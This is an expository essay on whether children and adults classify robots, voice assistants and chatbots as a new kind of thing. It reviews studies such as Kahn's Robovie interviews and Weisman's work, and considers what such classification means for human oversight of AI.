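# Do people treat conversational AI as a new kind of thing, and what does that mean for human oversight?

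## What it means to classify a thing as a person, an animal or an object

Conversational AI means systems that hold a dialogue in ordinary language, by voice or text. It includes voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant, which many families use through a smart speaker at home, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. People describe these systems in ways that fit neither a living thing nor an ordinary machine. For example, a five-year-old who has just talked to a smart speaker may say that it is not alive but is very clever and might be sad.

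That child is a composite of real details. For *Learning with Conversational Agents*, Xu (2020) had 28 children aged three to six talk to a Google Home Mini for about forty minutes each, then interviewed them and had them draw it. One child called it "something very special that can talk like us but not a person". Another drew raindrops and explained that it rains inside when Google is sad. Only five of the 28 described the speaker as a living thing, but 26 said it was smart and 19 said it could feel emotion. So at least 14 children said the speaker could feel emotion but did not describe it as living.

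Older children give similar answers. Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, interviewed and surveyed Scottish pupils aged six to eleven. One girl thought people had programmed Alexa to be smart. She also called it a friend, proposed a gravestone in the garden if it broke, and wondered "how does she know that much if she's 6". In the survey, 28% of the children said their smart speaker had feelings, 35% said it did not, and 37%, the largest group, said "maybe".

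To make sense of such answers, psychologists use the idea of an ontological category, a basic kind of being, such as person, animal or artifact, that people use to judge what to expect of a thing. Most categories are much less informative. Learning that something is red, or that it belongs to your aunt, tells you little else about it. But someone who has never seen a numbat and hears that it is an animal knows that it eats, was once smaller and will die. A snath is the handle of a scythe, but someone who hears only that it is an artifact will assume that somebody made it for a purpose, and will probably ask what the purpose is. People don't ask what a numbat is for, and "the snath is hungry" sounds more like nonsense than like a false statement.

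Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, separates the question of what kind of thing something is from the question of which causal forces act on it. People have to answer both about anything they meet. Everyday biology helps them predict what a thing will do if it can grow and fall ill, but it doesn't help with billiard balls. Answering either question helps answer the other. Someone who knows that a platypus is an animal will expect it to grow and fall ill, and someone who sees an unfamiliar thing growing and falling ill has a reason to count it as an animal.

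A folk ontology is the system of basic kinds that ordinary people use to classify things, whether or not it is correct. Someone who thinks plants are not alive is wrong about biology, but that belief is still part of their folk ontology. Similarly, if most children in a study attribute feelings to a smart speaker, that is a finding about the children and not evidence that the speaker feels anything. If every adult denied that chatbots have feelings, that would not be evidence against such feelings either.

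### Living and non-living things

The categories of person, animal and artifact rest on a coarser division between animate and inanimate things. Children begin to make this distinction in infancy, as Xu's review of the research describes, and refine it into adolescence. They consider whether a thing seems to think or feel and how it acts or speaks. Things that show only some of these signs are harder to classify than things that show all or none of them. Young children also rely heavily on movement, which leads them to mistake plants for inanimate things and toy cars for animate ones.

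The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget started the modern debate by asking children whether things such as the sun, the wind or a bicycle were alive. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929), he described how young children grant life to anything active or useful, later only to things that move, then only to things that move by themselves, and at about eleven or twelve only to animals and plants. He called the early tendency to see objects as alive animism. On this account, a child who thinks a smart speaker might be sad is making an ordinary mistake and will grow out of it.

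Susan Carey, an American developmental psychologist, offered a different explanation in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985). She argued that young children do not yet have a separate theory of biology and understand animals by comparison with people, as beings that want things and act. In her account, they work out how eating, growing and dying are connected in the body only between the ages of about four and ten. Other researchers think preschoolers understand more biology than she claimed. One of her experiments is relevant to machines. She told children that people have a spleen and asked what else has one. The children thought a toy monkey was more like a person than a worm was, but they were more likely to say that the worm had a spleen, so they were judging by category rather than resemblance.

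Neither account fully explains the child with the speaker, who does not mistake it for a living thing. Weisman's survey of the research on robots finds that only very young children think robots are alive, while people of all ages are comfortable treating them as things that plan, remember and reason. The evidence is more mixed on whether people see robots as having emotions and relationships. People therefore apply everyday psychology to robots without everyday biology, though they normally apply the two together.

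Researchers disagree about how unusual social machines are. Some psychologists propose that these machines are becoming a basic category of their own (the new ontological category hypothesis), but Weisman doubts that robots are as exceptional as that suggests. The line between animate and inanimate may never have been clear. Young children have always had trouble classifying plants. Germs and spirits are also hard to classify, and a ghost has a mind and relationships but no working body.

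Anthropomorphism is an older word for what the child is doing, which is crediting something that is not human with human traits. In *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, Festerling and Siraj (2021) use the word more broadly, to cover how people behave towards a thing and feel about it as well as what they think of it, and they find little agreement in the literature on a precise definition. This looseness causes problems because people can treat a thing as human without believing that it is. A man may thank Alexa for the weather forecast out of habit without supposing that it enjoys the thanks. Festerling and Siraj point out that children who treat a toy as a person generally know that they are pretending. Someone who swears at a printer still regards it as an object and will throw it away when it stops working.

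### How psychologists measure perceived minds

Mind perception is people's judgment of which mental capacities something has. Researchers usually study it by asking about many capacities and looking for a pattern in the answers, because asking only whether a robot "has a mind" gets a crude answer.

The best-known study of this kind is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which used online surveys to compare how people saw the minds of thirteen characters. These included a frog, a spaniel, a five-month-old baby, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babble. Each survey covered one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain. Respondents saw the characters two at a time and marked on a five-point scale which was more capable of it. The researchers analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

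Averaging the answers gives a table with thirteen rows, one for each character, and eighteen columns, one for each capacity. What matters next is whether the columns rise and fall together. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, and the low scorers match as well, then one number per character can stand in for both. Principal components analysis is a standard method for finding the few numbers that reproduce most of such a table. Here two were enough, and Gray and colleagues named them experience and agency. With ratings on a standardized scale, the result looks like this:

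rating of a character on a capacity ≈ *a* × (its experience score) + *b* × (its agency score)

Each capacity has its own weights *a* and *b*, called loadings. For hunger they are 0.97 and 0.15, so hunger is almost purely a matter of experience. For self-control they are 0.18 and 0.97. The sum of a capacity's squared loadings is the share of the variation in its column that the two scores account for. That share is about 96% for hunger and about 81% for joy, the capacity that fits worst.

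Experience here means the perceived capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear or pleasure. Agency, or more plainly "intelligence", is the perceived capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. The two overlap in places. Thought loads 0.68 on experience and 0.73 on agency, and consciousness splits just as evenly. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, respondents saw ordinary adults as having both, and a man in a persistent vegetative state as having some experience and very little agency.

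Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, called the two-part conclusion premature. They objected that the correlations in the 2007 study were calculated across characters, so the two dimensions describe how a frog differs from a baby or from God, but not necessarily how people divide up mental life itself. Weisman and colleagues looked at which capacities people tend to grant or deny together. Across four studies, they found three clusters, which they named body, heart and mind.

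In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) give hunger and tiredness as examples of the body, love and knowing right from wrong as examples of the heart, and remembering things and making choices as examples of the mind. These clusters cut across the older scheme because the heart includes both a feeling and a moral ability. They also suit machines rather well. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023), summarizing the 2017 work in *The minds of machines*, note that adults who saw a still picture of a humanoid robot granted it a mind but neither a body nor a heart.

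*Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* reports four studies in which a single scale, running from no mind to a highly developed mind, was enough to describe people's judgments without a second dimension. But the things they judged included chairs and rocks, and the large gap between having a mind and having none may well have obscured subtler differences. Those differences matter for conversational AI because a single scale cannot show that someone considers a machine clever but without feelings.

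The table below shows how one person's judgments might look under both models. It is an illustration, and the entries are not measured scores.

| | Experience | Agency | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | high | high | high | high | high |
| Dog | high | fairly low | high | medium | medium |
| Humanoid robot | low | medium | none | low | medium |
| Chatbot | low | high | none | low | high |

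The chatbot row has some support in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, where children credited a chatbot called SmartBot with about as much agency as a human, Ms. Shelby, but significantly less experience. Under the two-dimensional model, the dog is nearly the reverse, high in experience and low in agency. Calling either "human-like" would therefore be true on one dimension and misleading on the other.

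### From classification to human oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system, notice its errors, and correct, overrule or stop it. For example, a nurse who checks the replies a chatbot drafts for patients has to keep reading carefully even after two hundred good drafts. If a draft gives the wrong dose, she has to know enough to recognize the error, and then trust her own judgment over a confidently worded, well-written paragraph. If the errors continue, she needs the authority to switch the system off and must be willing to do so.

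Her view of what the system is could matter at each of these points, because people expect different kinds of things to fail in different ways. A working calculator gets its sums right, and a colleague who doesn't know the answer will usually hesitate or say so. A chatbot can give a wrong answer in the same even tone as a right one, so the habits she learned with calculators and colleagues won't help her spot the error.

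The suggested link between a child's drawing of a smart speaker and the nurse's job is that people classify a system by cues such as a voice, a name or a quick reply, and then form expectations based on that classification. Those expectations would shape what people do, including how far they act on the system's output, which is different from how far they say they trust it. What they do would then determine whether oversight works.

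Xu's study shows the start of this chain and a hazard in it. The researchers had programmed the speaker to repeat what a child told it and to give a friendly, generic reply whenever it failed to understand. Children took both behaviors as signs of intelligence, even though the generic reply was there to cover a failure. One child said that Google was smart "because it always talks back to me".

The later links are less secure. People can behave alike while classifying a thing differently. Duke University's account of the work by Flanagan and colleagues describes two ten-year-olds who both said it was not okay to yell at the technology. One worried that "the microphone sensors might break", while the other thought that "the robot will actually feel really sad". People may also respond directly to a cue without classifying the thing at all, like the man who thanks Alexa out of habit. The influence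 can also run backwards, since a few bad experiences with a chatbot may change what a person expects of it and eventually what kind of thing she takes it to be.

How much classification affects people's behavior is therefore an open question. If the effect is large, teaching overseers what sort of thing a chatbot is should make them better at catching its mistakes. If it is small, the teaching may barely change their habits, and an employer would do better to change the cues.

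## The claim that robots and chatbots form a new category, and its rivals

The idea that machines might need a category of their own dates back to the first home computers. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied how children reacted to computers and electronic toys for *The Second Self* (1984). According to MIT Media Lab's *Should children form emotional bonds with robots?*, she argued that computers fall between the animate and the inanimate, and so lead people to re-examine their own minds. She found small children fascinated by whether a computerized toy was alive, dead or something else.

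A child who wonders whether a toy is "something else" doesn't yet have a category for it. In 2004 Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues went further. They suggested that children might come to understand lifelike robots as neither alive nor not alive, but as something altogether different. Severson and Carlson (2010), in *Behaving as or behaving as if?*, then listed five kinds of evidence that this idea would need:

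- Children's answers cut across the familiar categories, for example by granting a robot feelings but no biology.
- Children believe those answers and are not pretending.
- Children think the robot's abilities do the same job as human ones in a different way, much as a fish breathes through gills.
- The answers do not disappear as children grow up, though they may become more detailed.
- Children who grow up with more sophisticated robots are more likely than earlier generations to see them as beings of a unique kind.

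Severson and Carlson thought early studies already supported the claim that robots cut across existing categories. In one study of a robot dog, 21% of children aged seven to fifteen said it was alive and 74% said it could have feelings. They considered it an open question whether the children meant what they said.

A year later, *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (Kahn, Reichert and colleagues, 2011) argued that several lines of evidence now pointed towards a new category. It limited the hypothesis to robots and other "embodied" systems with a persona. ChatGPT has no body, so extending the hypothesis to it requires a further argument. Voice assistants are a borderline case. Festerling and Siraj point out that a robot seems self-contained, whereas Alexa seems to be in several rooms at once and to draw on the internet. Children also outgrow robot toys and rarely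 see adults talking to them, but they often see their parents talking to Alexa. If a new category comes from long exposure, a voice assistant may be more likely to create one than a robot dog.

The best-known evidence comes from *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012). Ninety children aged nine, twelve and fifteen each spent fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, then answered questions for fifty minutes. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% would not choose. One child called it "half living, half not". Kahn and colleagues compared this to asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. A sensible person might answer "neither" or "both", because orange is a third color made by mixing the two. They said the suggestion that robots are like this was highly speculative.

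They also wrote that people may be creating "a new ontological being". That is a claim about what robots are, but interviews with children can only support a claim about children. Kahn himself had earlier distinguished what a humanoid robot is from what people attribute to it, as Fantasia, Brinck and Balkenius recount in *Making Sense with Social Robots*. How people ought to classify robots is a separate question. In *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, Parviainen and Turja (2021) propose a new term for machines that are lifelike but lifeless, partly because they think that grouping robots with pets demeans animals. They could be right about that even if nobody actually thinks of such machines as a separate category.

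The fullest statement of the hypothesis is Kahn and Shen's (2017) book chapter *NOC NOC, Who's There?* ("NOC" stands for "new ontological category"). In Weisman's summary, its key prediction is that today's adults may go on treating robots as exceptions to the division between animate beings and inanimate objects, but children who grow up among social robots will find them normal and will have a third category, perhaps "social technology", with the same standing as "animal" and "artifact".

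### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. The first, which few researchers dispute, is that people give mixed answers about these machines. The second, stronger claim is that these mixed answers come from one stable, unified concept. The third and strongest is that children who grow up with the machines will keep that concept as adults.

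A child can hold several beliefs about Alexa without having a new category for it. Suppose a nine-year-old says that Alexa is not alive, is very clever and might be sad. She may have formed each belief separately, because her mother told her Alexa was a machine, it knew the capital of Mongolia, and its voice once sounded flat. If she does have a category, she should be able to use it to predict what other members are like, just as someone told that a numbat is an animal expects it to eat and breathe. If she is told that a talking car is "the same sort of thing as Alexa", she should expect it to be clever and unable to get sick, without having to check.

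None of Severson and Carlson's five kinds of evidence directly tests whether people's beliefs about robots and chatbots form a category in the sense that "animal" is one. A child could sincerely hold a patchwork of beliefs about Alexa, still hold them at thirty and share them with her whole generation. Those beliefs would supply all five kinds of evidence without forming such a category.

The generational claim is harder to test, because age and generation are easy to confuse. If ten-year-olds in 2026 credit chatbots with feelings more often than forty-year-olds do, the reason may be that they belong to a new kind of generation, or only that they are younger. Severson and Carlson therefore recommend following several age groups over many years. Even then, differences between generations could reflect changes in the machines, since a ten-year-old in 2010 was judging a robot dog and one today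 may be judging a system that can discuss almost anything. To isolate the effect of growing up with such machines, researchers would have to show both generations the same one.

Festerling and Siraj suggest how a generational change could happen. According to a widely cited theory of anthropomorphism, people use what they know about humans to guess what goes on inside a machine. But a child who has talked to Alexa since infancy may never have learned that only humans talk. Her concept of a human would then differ from her grandmother's, and it could be misleading to say that she treats Alexa "as if" it were human. Festerling and Siraj cite some supporting studies but say that they cannot prove this explanation.

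### Plants, germs and spirits

Weisman accepts that people give mixed answers about robots, but she doubts that robots are exceptional, and so she questions whether they are causing an unprecedented change in how people think. People lived with plants, germs and spirits long before they had robots. Plants have always been essential to human survival, and people in different cultures understand them differently. Germs are hard to classify because a virus reproduces and evolves but is inert on its own.

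She allows that robots may be odd in a new way. People seem to regard a robot as animate in some senses and inanimate in others, whereas a germ or a ghost might count as neither. The older cases count against the claim that a new category would be unprecedented, since people may well have formed new ones before, but they don't rule one out. Parviainen and Turja cite research suggesting that in animistic cultures such as Japan, people already place robots and even smartphones between the living and the lifeless. If so, a third category may owe as much to animistic tradition as to the machines themselves.

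Weisman asks two questions about a thing, what kind it is and which causal forces act on it. She considers four sorts of force. Physical forces such as gravity act on everything with a body. Biological forces include illness and growth, psychological forces include goals and memories, and social forces include relationships. People think all four act on humans. They think a robot is subject to gravity and driven by goals, and children are more willing than adults to say it has relationships, but only the youngest think it can fall ill. Spirits are a more extreme case, because people think they have goals and relationships but no biology or weight.

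The answers to the two questions shape each other, in what Weisman calls a "cycle of mutual constitution". For example, a family might regard Alexa as an appliance and, believing that appliances have no relationships, conclude that nobody needs to apologize to it. Here the category determines which forces apply. The influence can also run the other way. A child who notices that Alexa remembers things and chats but never eats, sleeps or gets older may invent a category for it if nothing else she knows behaves like that.

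Weisman illustrates the cycle with how children come to understand living things. A young child thinks of eating as food going in and waste coming out. Later she learns that food fuels the body, and this makes it easier to see that plants need nourishment too. She can now group plants and animals together as living things, which gives her a reason to look for other things they share, such as reproduction.

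On this view, a new category for social machines is one possible outcome among several. Weisman also suggests studying how people reason about robots' minds by testing whether they assume robots have biological limits. Tiredness impairs human thinking, so people might mistakenly expect a robot to work less well at night. Someone who expects a chatbot to get careless towards the end of a long day is making the same mistake. If people never make this mistake, they can apparently apply everyday psychology to machines without also applying everyday biology.

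### Confusion that learning removes

The simplest rival explanation is Piaget's, that children who credit machines with feelings are making a mistake they will outgrow. Some of the best evidence for it comes from Saylor and colleagues (2010), who found that four-year-olds grouped a humanoid robot with inanimate things, while three-year-olds varied. Flanagan and colleagues also note in *Minds of Machines* that younger children hold such beliefs about technology more strongly than older ones. In the Robovie study, about two-thirds of the nine- and twelve-year-olds said the robot had feelings, compared with 43% of the fifteen-year-olds.

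The figure fell only to 43%, though, and 70% of the fifteen-year-olds still called Robovie intelligent. Kahn and colleagues did not interview adults, and they point out that adolescents might be the most skeptical age group, in which case the decline could reverse in adulthood.

Learning also seems to affect some beliefs and not others. Severson and Carlson describe a study in which children with more experience of robots were less likely to think a robot was alive but more likely to think it was intelligent, though not in the way people or animals are. In another study, five-year-olds said robots had no brains, while seven- and eleven-year-olds said a robot had a brain, but not one identical to a human's. Confusion may explain why very young children think robots are alive, but it does much less to explain why older children think robots are intelligent.

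Researchers were secretly operating Robovie by remote control, because no robot of the time could have managed the conversation alone. At the end of the interview, 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was controlling it. Because a person was in fact controlling it, the children were right to think they had been talking to something that understood them. The study is therefore a poor test of whether children overrate machines, though it is more useful for learning how they judge a machine that converses well.

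### Automatic social responses

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford found that adults apply social rules to ordinary computers. People who had used a computer tutor gave more polite feedback about it when they answered on the same computer than when they filled in a paper form. In another experiment, a computer taught people facts in either a male or a female voice. Those who heard the male voice said it knew more about technology than romance, and those who heard the female voice said the reverse.

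When asked, participants in this research said that it was inappropriate to credit computers with human traits. Nass and his colleagues concluded that people follow social scripts without thinking, a view known as "computers are social actors". A major advantage of this view is that it does not assume people have formed a new category or hold false beliefs about computers. It explains why someone might thank Alexa for the weather forecast, and it predicts that they would be a little embarrassed if asked why.

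The usual reply is that automatic responses cannot explain what people say after they have had time to think. The Robovie interviews lasted fifty minutes, and the interviewer sometimes pressed the children to justify their answers. People also differ in ways that an automatic response would not predict. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) describe three Danish adults who met a drinks-serving robot called Smooth. When the robot said "Cheers!", one woman lifted her glass and said "Cheers" back. Her two companions ignored its greetings, and one watched it out of the corner of his eye.

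Nass and Reeves were mainly explaining behavior, while the category hypothesis is mainly about belief, so both could be right. This difference weakens behavioral evidence for a new category, because a hug or a polite reply reveals little about how a child classifies a robot. When Robovie asked for a hug, 94% of the children gave it one, but 48% said that it was not a living being, so at least 42% hugged something they did not consider alive.

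### Depictions and pretence

Clark and Fischer try to explain why people talk to a robot as though it were somebody when they know it is a machine. They propose that people see a robot as a depiction of a character, much as they see a puppet. When the robot stops moving, people may wonder whether the character has fallen asleep or the battery has died.

Clark and Fischer distinguish three things that a viewer can attend to. With Kermit the Frog, these are a piece of cloth with a hand inside it, the cloth seen as a frog's face and body, and Kermit himself, a talking frog whom the audience imagines. People switch between these effortlessly. Beth toasted the robot, Smooth, and a moment later turned to her friends and spoke Danish in front of it, which would have been very rude in front of an English-speaking guest. She also ignored that Smooth has no arms and could not have raised a glass. Clark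 and Fischer classify Siri and Alexa as depictions too, so their account extends to conversational AI without a body.

This account can explain mixed answers. When a child says that Alexa is sad but isn't alive, "sad" may describe the character and "isn't alive" the device. In the same way, someone could say that Hamlet is dying and that the actor is fine.

Critics of Clark and Fischer objected that people treat robots as real social agents. Förster, Broz and Neerincx argued that robots are already a separate category in people's minds, and Friedman and Tasimi suggested that people might see them as genuine agents with limited minds. Clark and Fischer replied in *On depicting social agents* (2023) that if people see an object "as" a real agent, it must not be one, and so it depicts one. That doesn't follow, because a walker who mistakes a stick for a snake sees it as a real snake, yet the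 stick doesn't depict anything. The underlying problem, which Malle and Zhao (2023) identify, is that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Every robot could be a depiction even if most people who meet one don't think of it that way.

Clark and Fischer have a better answer to the objection that people's feelings about robots are real. They argue that audiences cry real tears at films about invented people, and an owner can likewise feel real affection for a robot dog while knowing exactly what it is.

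Chatbots are harder for the account to explain. Kermit's opinion about taxes is part of a performance, but someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline wants the correct date and may act on it. Clark and Fischer accept that people exchange real information with a depicted character, and a puppet could read out a real deadline. Still, someone who uses a chatbot as a reference work all day may not be imagining a character.

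Pretence is closely related to depiction, and Clark and Fischer think people who talk to a robot are pretending to talk to its character. Severson and Carlson report that about two-thirds of children aged three to seven have an invisible friend, give a toy a personality or act out a character. But by age twelve, only 9% say they have an imaginary companion. If pretence explained the Robovie results, the twelve-year-olds should have credited the robot with much less than the nine-year-olds did, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

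Severson and Carlson add that pretending usually involves creative control. A child decides what her doll is like, but a robot comes with its personality built in. They concede that a child who builds or steers a robot might well pretend with it. By the same reasoning, an adult who tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate can pretend more easily than one who just asks it a question.

Severson also tested this directly, in a study that Kahn and colleagues describe. She asked seven- and ten-year-olds about Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and about other things, including a stuffed dog. When a child said that one of them could feel, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog but not about Pleo. Early results from a later study of hers were less clear-cut. KNKX's *'Sort of' alive* (2013) reported that at least half of the children were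 not just pretending about the dinosaur, so as many as half may have been.

Both lines of research depend on people being aware of how they think about robots. Rueben (2023) argues in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult* that people may be unable to report accurately whether they see a robot as a depiction. Similarly, a seven-year-old who says she isn't pretending may be mistaken.

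People can also describe a machine as having thoughts without believing that it does or pretending to believe it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, discusses people who describe small moving geometric shapes as having beliefs and desires without believing that the shapes have minds. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which a person treats something as having beliefs and goals because doing so helps predict its behavior. "It thinks I live in Ohio" is a convenient way to explain why a chatbot keeps suggesting restaurants in Cleveland. A researcher who records that sentence as a belief about the chatbot's mind may be misreading a figure of speech.

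### What each account predicts

The table lists what researchers should find if each account is correct. Most of the predictions for a new category come from Severson and Carlson. Many of the others are inferred from the accounts, whose supporters might word them differently.

| Account | Age | Exposure to the machines | Consistency across questions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New category | Mixed answers last into adulthood and become more detailed | People who grow up with the machines hold the view more firmly | Each person gives a stable mixture and extends it to similar machines | Fits the mixture, and resembles neither how people treat pets nor how they treat tools |
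| Old, blurred boundary (Weisman) | Answers change as people learn which forces act on what | New experience can change the category, and the category can change how people read the experience | Answers are orderly by type of force, with psychology but no biology | Depends on which forces people think apply |
| Confusion | Mixed answers fade in childhood | More experience brings fewer mistakes | Answers waver and give way to explanation | Social treatment fades with the mistake |
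| Automatic responses | Much the same in children and adults | Familiarity makes little difference | People deny that the machine has a mind when they stop to think | Social even in people who deny it a mind |
| Depiction | Lasts into adulthood | Practice makes switching easier | Answers depend on whether the question seems to be about the character or the device | Switches quickly between the two |
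| Pretence | Declines as pretend play does | Matters less than the chance to invent a personality | People admit to pretending when asked | Stops when the game stops |

Several accounts share predictions, so some popular tests do less to distinguish them than they seem to. Mixed answers from adults would count against simple confusion, but would not favor the new-category account over the depiction account. To separate those two, a researcher could ask both "Is Alexa sad?", which invites an answer about the character, and "Is the speaker on the shelf sad?", which invites one about the device. Someone with a single concept of a talking machine should answer both questions the same way.

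### The averaging problem

The column on consistency is the hardest to fill from published studies, because they mostly report group averages. Suppose researchers ask a hundred children whether a robot is alive, score "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and find an average of 0.5. That average could mean that every child thinks the robot is something in between, or that fifty are sure it is alive, fifty are sure it isn't, and none thinks it is anything unusual.

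If the children can only say yes or no, even a list of their individual answers won't show whether they have firm but opposing opinions or see something in between. A child who sees an in-between thing still has to choose an answer, and a hundred such children who choose at random will split about evenly. Asking each child twice would help, because those with firm opinions would repeat their answers, while about half of those choosing at random would change theirs.

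A better solution is to offer a middle answer and score it as 0.5. The average is then:

average = (share saying "yes") + 0.5 × (share saying "in between")

For Robovie this gives 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.33. A group in which 33% said yes and 67% said no would have the same average, even though no child in it thought the robot was in between. Readers need the individual answers to see that 38% of the children did not put Robovie on either side.

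A similar problem arises when researchers combine results from separate questions. In the Robovie study, 48% of the children said that the robot was not a living being, and 60% said that it had feelings. The share who gave both answers could be anywhere from 8% to 48%, so we can't conclude that the typical child saw a nonliving thing with feelings. If it was 8%, most of the children who said the robot was not living would also have denied that it had feelings, and few would have held the combination that makes the hypothesis interesting.

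Kahn and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sorting the children into four clusters based on their whole pattern of answers, including social and moral ones. They also scored each child from 0 to 4 on how much of a mental life the child granted Robovie. The average across all the children was 2.74, but the cluster averages were 3.90, 3.39, 1.63 and 1.04. The lowest-scoring cluster contained 25 of the 90 children, including 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds. The children did not share a single view of Robovie that a new category could explain, though some of them may have had such a category.

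Even a single child's answer of "in between" is ambiguous. It could mean that the robot belongs to a kind of its own, that it is partly alive, or that the child doesn't know. Carey's experiment with the spleen suggests a way to distinguish these meanings. A researcher could teach children an invented fact about a smart speaker, say that it has to "fep" every night, and ask what else feps. The informative cases would be a doll that sounds like the speaker but only plays recorded phrases, and a chatbot that converses only in text. Children who have a category for conversational machines should say that the chatbot feps and the doll does not.

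## How children classify robots and voice assistants

Between about 2005 and 2022, before most children had encountered a chatbot, developmental psychologists studied how children think about robots and voice assistants. They usually showed children a machine, asked whether it could do things like eat, think or feel, and looked for patterns in the answers. The results show fairly clearly which combinations of answers children give, and they allow a first test of the prediction that children who grow up with such machines will see them differently.

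### A friend that someone can sell

In the Robovie study, each child's fifteen minutes with the robot ended with an experimenter interrupting their guessing game. The experimenter told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair, since it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that being put in the closet didn't matter to it. Robovie replied that this hurt its feelings, and just before going in it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet."

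Kahn and colleagues then interviewed the children about Robovie's mind, its company and its moral claims. The table gives the percentage of children who clearly agreed with each statement. The researchers counted undecided and in-between answers as not agreeing.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Robovie can be sad | 70 | 73 | 46 | 64 |
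| Robovie has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Robovie could be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| I could trust Robovie with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have a vote for president | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
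| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

Most of the children could imagine Robovie as a friend, but very few objected to selling it. At least 66% must have accepted it as a possible friend without objecting to its sale. Kahn and colleagues concluded that humanoid robots do not fit easily into the categories of person, animal or artifact. Yet much of this pattern would also fit a dog. People buy and sell dogs, call them friends, credit them with feelings and think it wrong to shut a frightened one in a closet. The researchers did not ask the children the same questions about a dog, so the moral answers alone can't show that children put Robovie in a new category.

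Almost all the children (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all of them said it would be fine to put a broom there. The 54% who objected to putting Robovie there is about halfway between these results, but this reflects a split among the children and doesn't show that each child placed Robovie between a person and a broom. Fewer children met a stricter standard for moral reasoning, which required them to object, to keep objecting even if people in another country did this all the time, and to give a reason based on fairness or welfare. By this standard, 31% reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% about a person.

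The answers also depended on who was mistreating the robot. Kahn and colleagues asked the children to imagine aliens arriving on an Earth that had robots but no people. In this scenario, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell Robovie, and 79% said it would be wrong to crush it for recycling. The scenario was meant to remove human interests, such as those of the robot's owner, from the question. But it may also have made the children more likely to object, because invaders who enslave and crush the locals are the villains in most stories a nine-year-old knows.

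The children's answers are also hard to interpret because Robovie had told them about its feelings. A child who later said that Robovie could be sad may have inferred this from its behavior or simply believed what it said, and the script makes it impossible to tell which. The same problem arises whenever chatbots say they are happy to help.

Kahn and colleagues also had Robovie compliment each child on "orange" shoes that were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. When the interviewer asked these children why, 37% said that they had wanted to be polite or that the moment was awkward. One said that he had only just met Robovie and didn't want to "embarrass him".

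### Movement, conversation and a body

Robovie had a face, moved around and held a conversation, so its success with children does not show which of these mattered. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, varied movement and responsiveness separately. They showed four videos to 120 Korean children, forty each at ages three, four and five, and excluded children who had already encountered a humanoid or animal robot. In each video, a woman talked to Vex, a humanoid robot about half a meter tall. Vex moved in two videos and stood still in the other two. In one video of each pair, it answered the woman sensibly, with suitable facial expressions, and in the other it ignored her and uttered nonsense syllables.

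After each video, the children said whether Vex was alive and whether it ate, grew, breathed, had been born, could feel happy or unhappy, and could think. Three-year-olds tended to call it alive whatever it did. Five-year-olds called it alive more often when it responded to the woman, while movement made no significant difference. More than 70% of the five-year-olds said the version that both moved and responded was alive.

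Kim and colleagues also concluded that movement was what mattered to four-year-olds, but their data support this only weakly. If Vex's features had no effect at that age, differences at least as large as those they found would still occur about 10% of the time (p = 0.099). Researchers usually require less than 5%.

The five-year-olds used "alive" in a different sense from biologists. They seldom said that Vex ate, grew or breathed, and their answers about its mind predicted much better whether they called it alive. Each mental capacity that a five-year-old granted Vex, either feeling or thinking, multiplied the odds of her calling it alive by 3.94, which would raise a probability of 50% to about 80%. Studies that ask only whether a robot is alive may therefore overestimate how many children are confused about biology, since a five-year-old who says yes may mean that there is somebody there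 to talk to.

*Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots* (Somanader, 2008) found a similar split in American preschoolers. The more a robot behaved like a living thing, the more often the children credited it with psychological properties, but their answers about its biology and machinery stayed the same.

Kim and colleagues' result has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. The responsive Vex spoke real words in a humanlike voice and the unresponsive one babbled, so the children may have been reacting to intelligible speech more than to good timing. The children also always saw the most capable version last, so it may have looked more alive by contrast with the three before it.

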